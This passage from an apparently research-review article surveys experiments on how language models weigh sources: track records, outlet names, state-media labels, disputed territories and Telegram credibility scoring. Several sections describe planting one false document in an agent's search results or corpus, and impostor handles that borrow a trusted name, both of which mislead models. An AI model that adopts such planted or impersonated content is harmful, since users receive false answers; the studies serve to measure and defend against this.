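so that 0 means the model followed the others and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one thread the others averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then estimated 52–55%, which puts the analyst's influence between 0.82 and 0.91.

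Other cases were similar. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the average influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Yet Opus spotted the impossible interval every time when it reviewed the claim on its own. In the threads with that interval, Opus questioned it in 15.4% of its reasoning traces and Sonnet in 29.4%. After raising the doubt, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%. A model that reasons step by step may therefore notice a weakness in a source and still not act on it. However, jargon that didn't suit the task gave the analyst little extra influence.

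### Knowing a source's record and using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models each source's record of accuracy, which the fictional newspapers lack. In their invented scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact. Checks have confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. Zhang and colleagues asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which account the model supported. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else.

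The table gives results for six of the 13 models, on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. In the last column, 100 means the model always sided with whoever had the better record, and 0 means the swap made no overall difference.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
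| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could tell which observer was more reliable, but they differed greatly in how much this affected their choices. Like the 38 reversals, this shows that a correct answer to a direct question can reveal little about a model's behaviour. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, identified the better record 99.2% of the time, yet swapping the records moved its choices by only 0.7 points, while changing the order of the text moved them by 43.7.

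Zhang and colleagues don't mark any choice as right or wrong. We can use Bayes' rule to help judge the choices if we take the records at face value and assume that nothing else favours either account. An observer who is right seven times out of eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1. The odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better observer, a probability of 87.5%. On those assumptions, GPT-6 Sol picked the more probable account every time, and the models that ignored the records made a mistake.

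### Agents that search for themselves

An agent, a model that runs its own searches, can look for more evidence when sources disagree, but in experiments it often doesn't. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total and placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it. GPT-5 made about as many searches and page reads in both conditions (an average of 6.45 without the article and 6.61 with it), and the models' stated confidence stayed high. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

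Shah and Ozgur plausibly suggest that agents rely too much on the top result. However, they didn't test the false article in lower positions, so its content may have misled the agents more than its position did.

*DRNOISE* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the kind of source matters. Its 100 tasks require an agent to piece together answers from business records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates. Adding one document that directly stated a false answer cut accuracy by 66 to 88 points in the four models that did well without it. A follow-up test with GPT-5.4 varied the source of the false answer. On the 81 tasks it had solved with the original records, the agent adopted the false answer 54.3% of the time when it came from an anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it came from a trade publication and 82.7% when it came from an official audit report.

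The anonymous forum post misled the agent less often than the other sources, which fits the pattern of models trusting institutions over individuals. The post was also written in a more hesitant tone, though, which could explain part of the gap. The official source was no more persuasive than the trade publication. Even the forum post misled the agent more than half the time, although the same collection contained better evidence.

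Much of the problem seems to be that the agent stops searching too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task with the false document present, compared with 7.1 without it. When the experimenters gave it the false document and all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. In some cases, however, the agent repeated the false answer even after its searches had returned records that disproved it. Neither experiment tested a GPT-6 model, and GPT-6 Sol used track records consistently, so newer agents may not fail as often.

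## Does the outlet's name outweigh the evidence in the report?

Schuster and colleagues gave both versions of each fact equal support, so they didn't test whether a model would favor a source label over stronger evidence. In real news, the more respected outlet can have the weaker evidence. Researchers have tested whether the outlet's name or the evidence matters more to a model by putting different outlets' names on the same article and, in some experiments, also varying how well the article supports its claims.

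### The same article under another name

Hovland and Weiss used this method on Yale students, and recent experiments on models usually add a version with no source. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated how much they agreed with statements, first with no author and then with various authors. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China" than when it was simply a person.

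Testing whether an outlet's name affects a model's choice of article requires changing the name, because the model may not mention it when asked to explain the choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models comparing two responses favoured those labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the label.

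*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to real news outlets. The researchers generated pairs of articles with the same meaning but different wording, put an outlet's name on each, and asked 12 models which article better met journalistic standards. The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B. One set of 60 outlets had 20 each from the American left, centre and right.

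Each outlet's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. If names had no effect, every outlet would score about 50% and the standard deviation of the scores would be near zero. If a model always followed one fixed ranking of the 60 outlets, the standard deviation would be about 29 points. The actual standard deviation was 18 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 21 for Qwen2.5 7B and 4 for a small DeepSeek model. It rose to 29 when GPT-4.1 mini ranked the outlets directly, with no articles to read. As in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated preference was stronger than the preference shown in its choices.

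A sensible preference for a source should also depend on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences for academic journals did. Models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about medicine and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. The subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

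### Separating the outlet from its politics

Khan and colleagues then turned to real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and picked the best. If it mostly picks the left-leaning article, the reason could be the article's content or the outlet's name. Hiding the names removes the second influence. If the names are swapped instead, a model that chooses only by content will pick the same articles as before, while one that chooses only by outlet will switch to the articles that now carry the left-leaning names.

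The larger models' choices changed noticeably when the outlet names changed. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models from the same companies chose much the same articles whatever the labels. Much of the larger models' apparent preference for left-wing content in the original choices came from the outlet names.

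Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, put numbers on a similar comparison. They gave five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning passage that could answer it, and told the models to cite only one. Their index is

citation preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100

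so 0 means an even split and 100 means that every citation went to the left-leaning passage.

In one example, both passages reported that the US added 216,000 jobs in December 2023. When the passages carried their real outlet names, GPT-4o cited the one from CNN Business. After the names were swapped, it cited the Fox Business passage, which was now labeled CNN Business.

The table gives the index in all three conditions. The last two columns are estimates of the text effect and the name effect, assuming that the two add up. The text effect is half the sum of the "shown" and "swapped" figures, and the name effect is half their difference.

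| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped | Text effect | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

Each estimated text effect is within one point of the index measured with names removed, so the assumption seems reasonable. The name outweighed the text in four of the five models, which supports the paper's title. In the fifth, GPT-4o, the text mattered more, and swapping the names did not reverse the lean.

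These effects are all small. An index of 10.64 means that about 55% of citations went to the left-leaning passage. The wording of the question had a far larger effect. GPT-4o's index was 24.44 when Dai and colleagues wrote the questions from the left-leaning passage alone, and −6.65 when they wrote them from the right-leaning passage alone.

The effect of the names persists with the left-slanted questions but is less consistent with the right-slanted ones, though Dai and colleagues say it persists with both. When the questions were right-slanted, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B cited right-leaning passages more often under their real outlets' names than under the names of left-leaning outlets. In these two models, the preferred outlet may depend on which side the question seems to come from.

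Swapping names separates the effect of an outlet's name from that of its text, but it can't show whether a model is responding to the outlet's politics or its reputation. AllSides classifies the Associated Press and *The New York Times* as left-leaning, and Breitbart and *The Epoch Times* as right-leaning. The left lean could therefore come from following professional reliability ratings, as Neves and colleagues proposed for direct ratings. Neither study compared left- and right-leaning outlets with the same reliability rating, which would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

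Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified a passage's political lean 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 63.6% of the time from the text alone, where guessing would give 50%. The correct answers were AllSides' ratings of outlets, so the first test mostly measured whether the model knew those ratings. The second test was hard partly because some articles, such as one about job figures, may have no lean to detect. The result is therefore further but indirect evidence that names affect which sources models cite. It shows that models know enough to favour outlets by politics, but not that they use this knowledge when choosing a citation.

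### Handles, web addresses and impersonation

The same outlet can appear under its name, a web address or a social media handle. Khan and colleagues found that most models treated these identifiers similarly as long as they looked alike. One exception was Associated Press Fact Check, which GPT-4.1 nano preferred in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the link to its X account. A model with no preference would choose an outlet 50% of the time, so the handle removed nearly all of the advantage. The outlet's ordinary web address did not have this effect.

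The model seems not to have connected "apfactcheck" with the Associated Press. An outlet can therefore lose credibility with a model just by posting under an abbreviation. More worryingly, an impostor could gain unearned credibility by registering a handle that spells out a trusted name. Khan and colleagues warn of this but did not test fake accounts.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify articles as left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), and attached invented outlet names made by joining parts of real ones, such as "HuffGuardian" and "BreitWire". In Qwen2.5 72B, the right-leaning names moved the average classification 0.45 to the right, and the left-leaning names moved it 0.28 to the left. The other four models' classifications also moved in the expected directions, though some moved much less.

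No outlet had published under these names, so the familiar fragments in them were enough to produce the effect. Park and Kim measured perceived political slant, and perceived credibility may not transfer as easily. Still, an outlet's name in a model's context is only text and doesn't prove that the outlet wrote the article.

### A respected masthead on a badly sourced story

Unlike these experiments, Liao and Cao's *Brand-as-Memory* deliberately made some articles better supported than others. It tested models that read news pages as images. Liao and Cao chose four outlets with high professional ratings (*The New York Times*, Reuters, *The Guardian* and the BBC) and four with low ones (the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*). They also wrote two versions of each of six articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway. Both versions had about the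 same facts and length, but the well-sourced one cited named people and public records, while the poorly sourced one used sensational language and phrases like "sources say".

Liao and Cao showed the model a screenshot and asked it to answer yes or no to "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is the natural logarithm of its odds. Zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. These are the averages for their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the equivalent probability of "yes" in brackets.

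| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated outlet | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Low-rated outlet | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

A poorly sourced article from a high-rated outlet got a "yes", and a well-sourced article from a low-rated outlet got a "no".

The Source-Override Index expresses this as a single number. Changing the outlet from low-rated to high-rated raised the log-odds by 5.87 for well-sourced articles and 5.79 for poorly sourced ones, an average of 5.83. Improving the sourcing raised them by 3.29 and 3.21, an average of 3.25. Liao and Cao fitted a regression in which each factor takes the value −1 or +1, so each coefficient is half of the corresponding gap: 2.92 for the outlet and 1.62 for the content. The index is then

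Source-Override Index = 2.92 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 1.8

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.41 to 2.36. A value above 1 means that the outlet moved the answer more than the sourcing did. In terms of odds, the better outlet multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 340 and the better sourcing by about 26.

The model could tell good sourcing from bad. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the content coefficient was 4.71 and the outlet coefficient was close to zero. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley found that models detect impossible statistics but still follow the analyst who supplied them.

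The index is not necessarily proof of a mistake, because the question asks about the news *source*, and the outlet's name is highly relevant to that. A careful human reader might also call Reuters a trustworthy source after reading one weak Reuters article. The result would be more troubling if the question had asked whether the article's claims were true.

The index also depends on which outlets and articles the researchers compare. *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* have very different reputations, while the two versions of each article shared the same facts, so less extreme outlets or worse articles would have given a lower number. The two groups of outlets also had different page designs, but with no masthead the gap between designs was only about 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 5.83 between outlets.

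### Differences between models and between cues

Liao and Cao repeated the test with seven models and four other cues. The domain test compared nytimes.com with infowars.com in the address bar. The author test compared the journalist Bob Woodward with "a contributor", and the authority test compared a named expert quoted in the text with an anonymous one. The format test compared a newspaper layout with a social media post.

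| Model | Outlet | Domain | Format | Authority | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

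The outlet outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models, and the index ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. Larger models generally distinguished more sharply between the eight outlets, but their index was not consistently higher, and in the Qwen pair the larger model had the lower index. A larger model can react more strongly to both the outlet and the evidence.

The expert quoted in the text had almost no effect in any model, and the author's name had little effect in most. Liao and Cao conclude that models respond to the outlet's identity and not to signs of authority in general. They also count format among the cues with no effect. That is harder to accept, because format outweighed the sourcing in InternVL3-2B and nearly equalled it in LLaVA-OV-7B.

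The weak effect of experts may also be specific to questions about the news source. Text models give experts a good deal of weight when answering factual questions. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested models on scientific, legal and medical problems and found that a person's endorsement of an answer influenced them more when that person's stated expertise was higher.

### Finding the credibility signal inside a model

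All the evidence so far comes from changing a model's input and observing its answer. Liao and Cao also examined the calculations between input and answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes its input in 28 layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the input, and the model produces its answer from the final layer's activations at the last position.

They first used a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's credibility score from the activations at one layer. On outlets not used to fit it, the probe was most accurate at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores. This shows that the activations contain information about credibility, but not that the model uses it. A simpler probe that only separated high-rated from low-rated outlets was already perfectly accurate at layer 1, probably because it could identify the names.

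Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a page from the *National Enquirer* and record its score.
2. Run it on the same page with the *Daily Mail*'s masthead and save the activations.
3. Run the *Enquirer* page again, but at one layer replace the activations at the last position with those saved from the *Daily Mail* run.
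4. Measure how far the score moves towards the *Daily Mail*'s.

Transfer measures how far the replacement moved the score toward the other outlet's, from 0 for no change to 1 for all the way. The *Enquirer*'s average score was −4.59 and the *Daily Mail*'s was +1.48, a gap of 6.07. Transfer was close to 0 up to layer 17. It was 0.37 at layer 19, which would raise the *Enquirer*'s score to about −2.3, and 0.85 at layer 21, which would raise it to about +0.6 and change the answer from "no" to "yes". InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer, showed a similar jump at about the same relative depth.

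Liao and Cao say that the credibility judgment forms at layers 19 to 21. But they replaced activations only at the last position, so their result may show only where the judgment reaches the position that produces the answer. The model may have identified the outlet earlier, at the positions that represent the masthead.

Steering changes the activations directly. Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks activations into features, and found one feature that was active for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*. They added this feature to the activations at layer 20 while the model read pages from high-rated outlets. The gap in scores between high- and low-rated outlets on poorly sourced articles fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The feature also lowered the scores of outlets they had not used to find it, including NPR and Al Jazeera, at 61% of the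 original rate.

Steering lowered the scores of the high-rated outlets, which brought them closer to the low-rated ones. The model kept only 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing, so it did not get better at weighing evidence. The change in scores shows that this internal signal affects the answer. *Who Endorsed It?* reports a more useful result in text models, where steering away from the influence of experts improved performance.

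Beyond the behavioural evidence, these internal experiments mainly help explain how the outlet's name and the report's sourcing combine. When Liao and Cao patched the effects of the outlet and the sourcing separately, both transferred about equally well at layers 19 to 21 (0.76 and 0.75). Both influences appear to feed into one score, with the outlet contributing more, so the model doesn't seem to ignore evidence once it has seen a bad name. Good sourcing also added about the same amount for high- and low-rated outlets. Bayes' rule is additive in the same way when odds and likelihood ratios are expressed as logarithms, so if the model is making an error, it may be in how much weight it gives each influence.

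Pradhan and Goley looked for a similar signal in two text models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. A probe for whether a message was written in the style of careful research scored 0.83 in one model and 0.92 in the other on subjects it had not been trained on, where 0.5 is chance. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. At the end of the prompt, just before answering, the models had a usable representation of whether a message looked rigorous, but apparently not of whether its statistics were possible. They might still compute this later, while reasoning.

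### Can a prompt remove the effect?

Studies disagree on whether telling a model to ignore the outlet reduces the outlet's influence. In Khan and colleagues' AllSides experiment, such an instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Both instructions that Dai and colleagues tried made the left lean stronger in nearly every case. But in Liao and Cao's experiment, a one-sentence instruction cut the gap between high- and low-rated outlets on poorly sourced articles by 89%, more than twice as much as steering did.

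The wording of the instructions explains part of this. Dai and colleagues asked for answers "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", without mentioning outlets. Their second instruction also asked the model to analyse each document's political bias first, which may have drawn more attention to the outlets' politics. Liao and Cao more specifically told the model to "weigh only the evidence in the article, ignore which outlet published it".

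But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues also gave specific instructions. They told models to disregard their preconceptions about certain news sources and "focus solely on the quality of the article", including whether it supported its claims with evidence.

A difference between models doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. Khan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 7B, and Liao and Cao's main model is an image-reading model from the same family. However, Liao and Cao tried their instruction only on that model, so it could fail on others.

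The tasks differ more. Liao and Cao made the quality of the sourcing easy to see, so a model could follow an instruction to rely on it. With that instruction, the effect of good sourcing in high-rated outlets rose from 3.29 to 8.02. The AllSides articles were real reports of the same event, often with similar evidence, so a model that tried to disregard the outlet might find little else to distinguish them. Another experiment by Khan and colleagues fits this explanation. When told to choose an Amazon seller by price, which is easy to compare, GPT-4.1 nano picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

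The instruction in Liao and Cao's experiment also changed the question. A model that is asked whether a news source is trustworthy, but told to ignore which outlet it is, can do little except judge the article. This may explain some of the 89% reduction.

The studies also measured success differently. Khan and colleagues measured the political balance of the chosen articles. If the left-leaning and centrist articles really were better, that balance would stay uneven even with a model that followed the instruction perfectly. They could have checked whether the model followed it by swapping the outlets' names with the instruction in place. Dai and colleagues did this, and the names had about as much influence as they did without instructions, so their instructions clearly failed.

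More detailed prompts seem to reduce the effect of outlet names further. Park and Kim had GPT-4.1 rewrite a prompt repeatedly, scoring it by how much outlet names still affected the model's judgments. After seven rounds, the prompt had grown from 550 to 2,969 characters and told the model to mark and score politically loaded words sentence by sentence. The average size of the shift caused by outlet names fell in all six models tested, by 42% to 69% in five of them and by 12% in Qwen2.5 72B. The task was to judge an article's political slant, and an article's wording provides plenty of evidence for that, so the result fits the idea that instructions help most when the model has clear evidence to use instead of the outlet's name.

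A smaller outlet effect isn't always an improvement. Liao and Cao consider most of the effect justified, because the model's scores largely follow professional ratings. It is harmful where the ratings or the model are wrong. For example, the model scored the *Daily Mail* above the *Mirror*, but Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mirror* higher. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that deleting outlet names would reduce the political lean but also remove a useful warning about unreliable sites. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses a better test, at least for questions with known answers. It keeps the evidence fixed, adds or removes the source label, and checks whether the answers that change become right or wrong.

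## How do models treat state media, wire services and anonymous channels?

The label "state media" is hard for a model to use well because it covers both the BBC and RT, the Russian government's international broadcaster. Schuster and colleagues found that models ranked fictional government sources above newspapers. But those sources were bodies such as a civil registry, and a government that keeps accurate birth records may still run a misleading television channel.

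### Seven levels of state control

*The State Media Matrix*, from the Media and Journalism Research Center's State Media Monitor project, classifies state and public media around the world by funding, governance and editorial control. An outlet meets the funding criterion if direct state support makes up at least 50% of its annual budget. It meets the governance criterion if the government owns a majority of it or appoints most of its board on political grounds. Editorial control is the hardest to assess because officials can apply pressure informally.

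*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting seven levels from most to least controlled. The table matches them to the three factors.

| Level | Mostly state-funded | State owns or governs | State controls coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Public | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Private | Often dependent on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
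| Independent State Funded and Managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent State Funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent State Managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent Public | No | No | No |

RT is in the top row and the BBC in the bottom one, although State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* lists the government's powers over appointments, funding and charter renewal as continuing pressures. The November 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *Global Study* puts 493 of 588 entries, or 83.8%, in the top three levels. A model that knows only that an unfamiliar outlet is state media therefore has good reason to suspect government control, but applying the same suspicion to the BBC would be a mistake.

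Some wire services are state media. Xinhua, China's national news agency, supplies more than 8,200 news organisations, and in its 2026 budget it tells staff that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people. Yonhap, South Korea's national agency, is much more independent. Its largest shareholder is a public commission, but State Media Monitor's *Yonhap News* (2026) classes it as Independent Public, partly because its journalists must approve the choice of editor-in-chief and government subscriptions made up only about 13.5% of its 2025 revenue. The government still has some leverage. It cut those payments from 27.9 billion won in 2023 to 5 billion in 2024, when Yonhap made an operating loss of about 10 billion won.

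The seven levels don't measure how tightly a government controls an outlet. In August 2026, State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* (2026) moved the agency one step down the table, from State Controlled to Captured Public, because of its finances, although the Party's control had not changed. Xinhua's accounts show that direct government funding makes up 29.3% of its 2026 budget. Another 50.6% comes from customers it doesn't name, some of whom may be state bodies. Xinhua would have kept the stricter label if it had published no accounts.

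A source's credibility level also can't replace a likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on which claim is being tested. When versions of a Chinese central government announcement differ, Xinhua's text is officially the correct one. Its report is therefore excellent evidence of what Beijing announced, but it may be weak evidence that the announcement is true.

### When the label changes

A government can take control of an outlet after a model has learned to trust it. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) reports that the Trump administration brought the agency, which runs Voice of America, directly under its control in early 2025. State Media Monitor classified the agency as Independent State Funded and Managed from 2022 to 2024 and has classified it as State Controlled since 2025.

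The 2026 classification is based on reported interference in coverage as well as funding cuts. In January 2026, for example, the American broadcaster NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four Voice of America journalists have since sued, alleging that managers suppressed coverage, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

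A model trained on text from before 2025 would have learned the earlier reputation. Researchers can make the reverse mistake by applying a new label to old articles. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to pages going back to 2013, which made 58.3% of the American pages in their English collection "controlled". With the 2024 labels, all of them would have been independent. They acknowledge this limit. Their outlet list also puts Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty under the agency's label, but State Media Monitor now says these separately incorporated networks need their own assessments. A test of trust in state media should therefore record each article's publication date as well as its publisher.

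### American, European and Chinese outlets

Khan and colleagues repeated their experiment with 20 outlets each from the United States, Europe and China, including some real state outlets. The Chinese group includes the state broadcaster China Media Group (listed with its international channel, CGTN), *People's Daily*, *China Daily*, *Global Times* and Xinhua. The European group has the BBC and 19 newspapers and magazines, such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*. The only wire services in the three groups are Xinhua and "China News", presumably the state agency China News Service. Reuters and the Associated Press were in a separate set, balanced by politics, so no model had to choose between Reuters and Xinhua.

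An appendix ranks the 60 outlets separately for each model, and the scores show that none of the 12 models always chose American and European outlets over Chinese ones. If a model had, the American and European outlets would have won about 67% of their comparisons on average and the Chinese ones about 16%, so the standard deviation of the scores would have been at least 24 points. The largest was 19.2, in Qwen2.5 7B, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 14.3. A milder preference would still fit these figures.

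As with the American outlets, the models had firmer preferences when they ranked the outlets directly. For seven of the 12 models, the standard deviation was above 28, close to that of a completely fixed ranking.

The experiment is a weak test of how models treat state control. Khan and colleagues grouped the outlets by geography alone, and the Chinese group mixes Party publications with commercial portals such as Sina and Sohu. A low score for a Chinese outlet could reflect its owner, its nationality or a model's unfamiliarity with it. The articles also gave little reason to consider ownership. For example, one covered a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain, a topic in which the Chinese government has no stake. A report on a naval collision near Taiwan would be a better test.

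### Disputed territories

Li and colleagues tested models on territories that governments openly dispute. They used BorderLines, an existing set of 720 questions about 251 such territories. For each question, a model must say which claimant the territory belongs to. Each question comes in several languages, which for Crimea are English, Russian and Ukrainian.

Before the model answered, software fetched the state media articles that most closely matched the question. Li and colleagues varied the language and country of the articles it searched. The articles were either in English, and so aimed mainly at foreigners, or in the languages of the outlets' home audiences. They came either from one country, matched to the language of the question, or from all the claimants. For a question in Russian, the software would search either Russian outlets alone or both Russian and Ukrainian outlets.

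News outlets from countries that claim the same territory can describe the same event in incompatible terms. In English-language articles, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B) answered with each of the four collections, which makes 16 settings. They also answered with no retrieved articles and with articles from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

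- **Agreement with Wikipedia** is how often the model's English answer names the same country as Wikipedia. Li and colleagues treat this as a measure of factuality.
- **Consistency** is how often answers to the same question in different languages agree. If a model says "Russia" in Russian but "Ukraine" in Ukrainian and English, one of the three pairs agrees.
- **Geopolitical bias** compares agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory with agreement in the other claimants' languages.

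The bias measure is a relative difference:

bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) ÷ agreement in the other claimants' languages

If a model agreed with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, its bias would be 100%.

State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 settings, left it about the same in six and raised it in two. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight settings and made no difference in the other. The 16 settings share the same questions and models, so they are weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments.

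Answers diverged most when the articles came from a single country's English-language media. The bias measure then exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, which means they agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the others. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners may be more polarising, or that models may adopt a biased view more readily when they read it in English. Translating each set of articles into the other language would help separate these explanations.

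### More consistent, but less factual?

When the collection included media from every claimant, all four models became more consistent across languages and less biased, whichever kind of article they read. But their agreement with Wikipedia also fell the most in this case, especially when they read articles written for home audiences.

These results are compatible because a model can be consistently wrong. If software searches the same collection whatever the language of the question, the model will tend to read similar articles and give similar answers. The larger publisher may also dominate a shared collection. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from outlets controlled by Russia with 4,066 from outlets controlled by Ukraine. A search for the closest matches could return mostly Russian articles, and the model's answers might then be consistent because one government publishes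 more. Li and colleagues didn't report how many of the retrieved articles came from each side.

The agreement measure uses only the English answers, which may explain part of the fall. If the software matched countries to languages strictly, an English question in the single-country condition would draw on outlets from English-speaking countries, most of which have no claim to the territory. The shared collection would replace those outlets with the claimants' own.

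Wikipedia is also a debatable standard. It supplied both the correct answers and one of the collections, so models that read Wikipedia had an advantage. The question is also ambiguous, because a territory can "belong to" the country that controls it or to the one with the better legal claim. Switching from one meaning to the other will change how often a model agrees with Wikipedia, even if the model gets no fact wrong. The governments concerned dispute all these territories, so a good answer would often describe the dispute, but the task makes the model pick one country.

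There is still a reasonable case for using Wikipedia. Its articles follow common editorial standards and a neutrality policy, which most claimants' media lack, and any fixed reference can show whether retrieved articles change a model's answers. The experiment shows that they do, but it gives much weaker support to the conclusion that the new answers were less factual.

Li and colleagues also didn't measure source preference. They never gave the same article two different outlets' names, so the models may have been responding entirely to what the articles said. They didn't report separate results for controlled and independent outlets either.

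### Scoring a message without knowing its source

A model can't judge a channel by its operator's reputation if nobody has identified the operator. Many anonymous channels use Telegram, a messaging app where people can broadcast to large audiences. In *The Tag is the Signal*, Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026) collected 9.37 million messages from 234 public Telegram channels and built Tag2Cred, a system that scores a message without using any information about its source. The channels were not all anonymous, but the method would work the same way if they were.

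To train and test the system, Wang and colleagues needed messages with known credibility. They took these labels from links. If a message linked to a website rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, they converted the site's two ratings into numbers between 0 and 1, where *c* is higher for lower credibility and *f* is higher for less factual reporting. They then combined them:

risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − f)

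A site with medium credibility (*c* = 0.5) and a "mostly factual" record (*f* = 0.4) has a risk of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If a message linked to several rated sites, Wang and colleagues used the highest risk among them. They labelled messages low-risk at 0.3 or below and high-risk at 0.8 or above, and left out the rest.

Two people tagged 633 messages by theme, type of claim, call to action (such as "join" or "buy") and evidence shown. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of these messages to tag the rest. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate each message's risk from its tags. They hid the links and tested the system on messages that linked to websites that were not in its training data.

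Tag2Cred classified 81.4% of the messages correctly, but a system that called every message high-risk might be right about three-quarters of the time, because most of the rated links led to unreliable sites. In the original collection, 62.8% went to low-credibility sites and 18.3% to high-credibility ones.

A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that a random high-risk message gets a higher score than a random low-risk one. Guessing gives 0.5. Tag2Cred averaged 0.871, and combining it with two models of the message's wording raised this to 0.901. GPT-4o mini, which read the message and estimated the risk without special training, averaged 0.838. The results varied considerably with the choice of test websites, so the order of these methods is uncertain.

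The call to action contained most of the useful information, with an AUC of 0.844 on its own, compared with 0.711 for the theme. In a later sample of 229,276 messages, those urging readers to join, subscribe, buy, invest or donate were more common among the 5% with the highest risk scores. Messages with charts or price graphs were also more common in this group, which included nearly 30% of them. Wang and colleagues link the highest scores partly to cryptocurrency promotion, which often uses charts.

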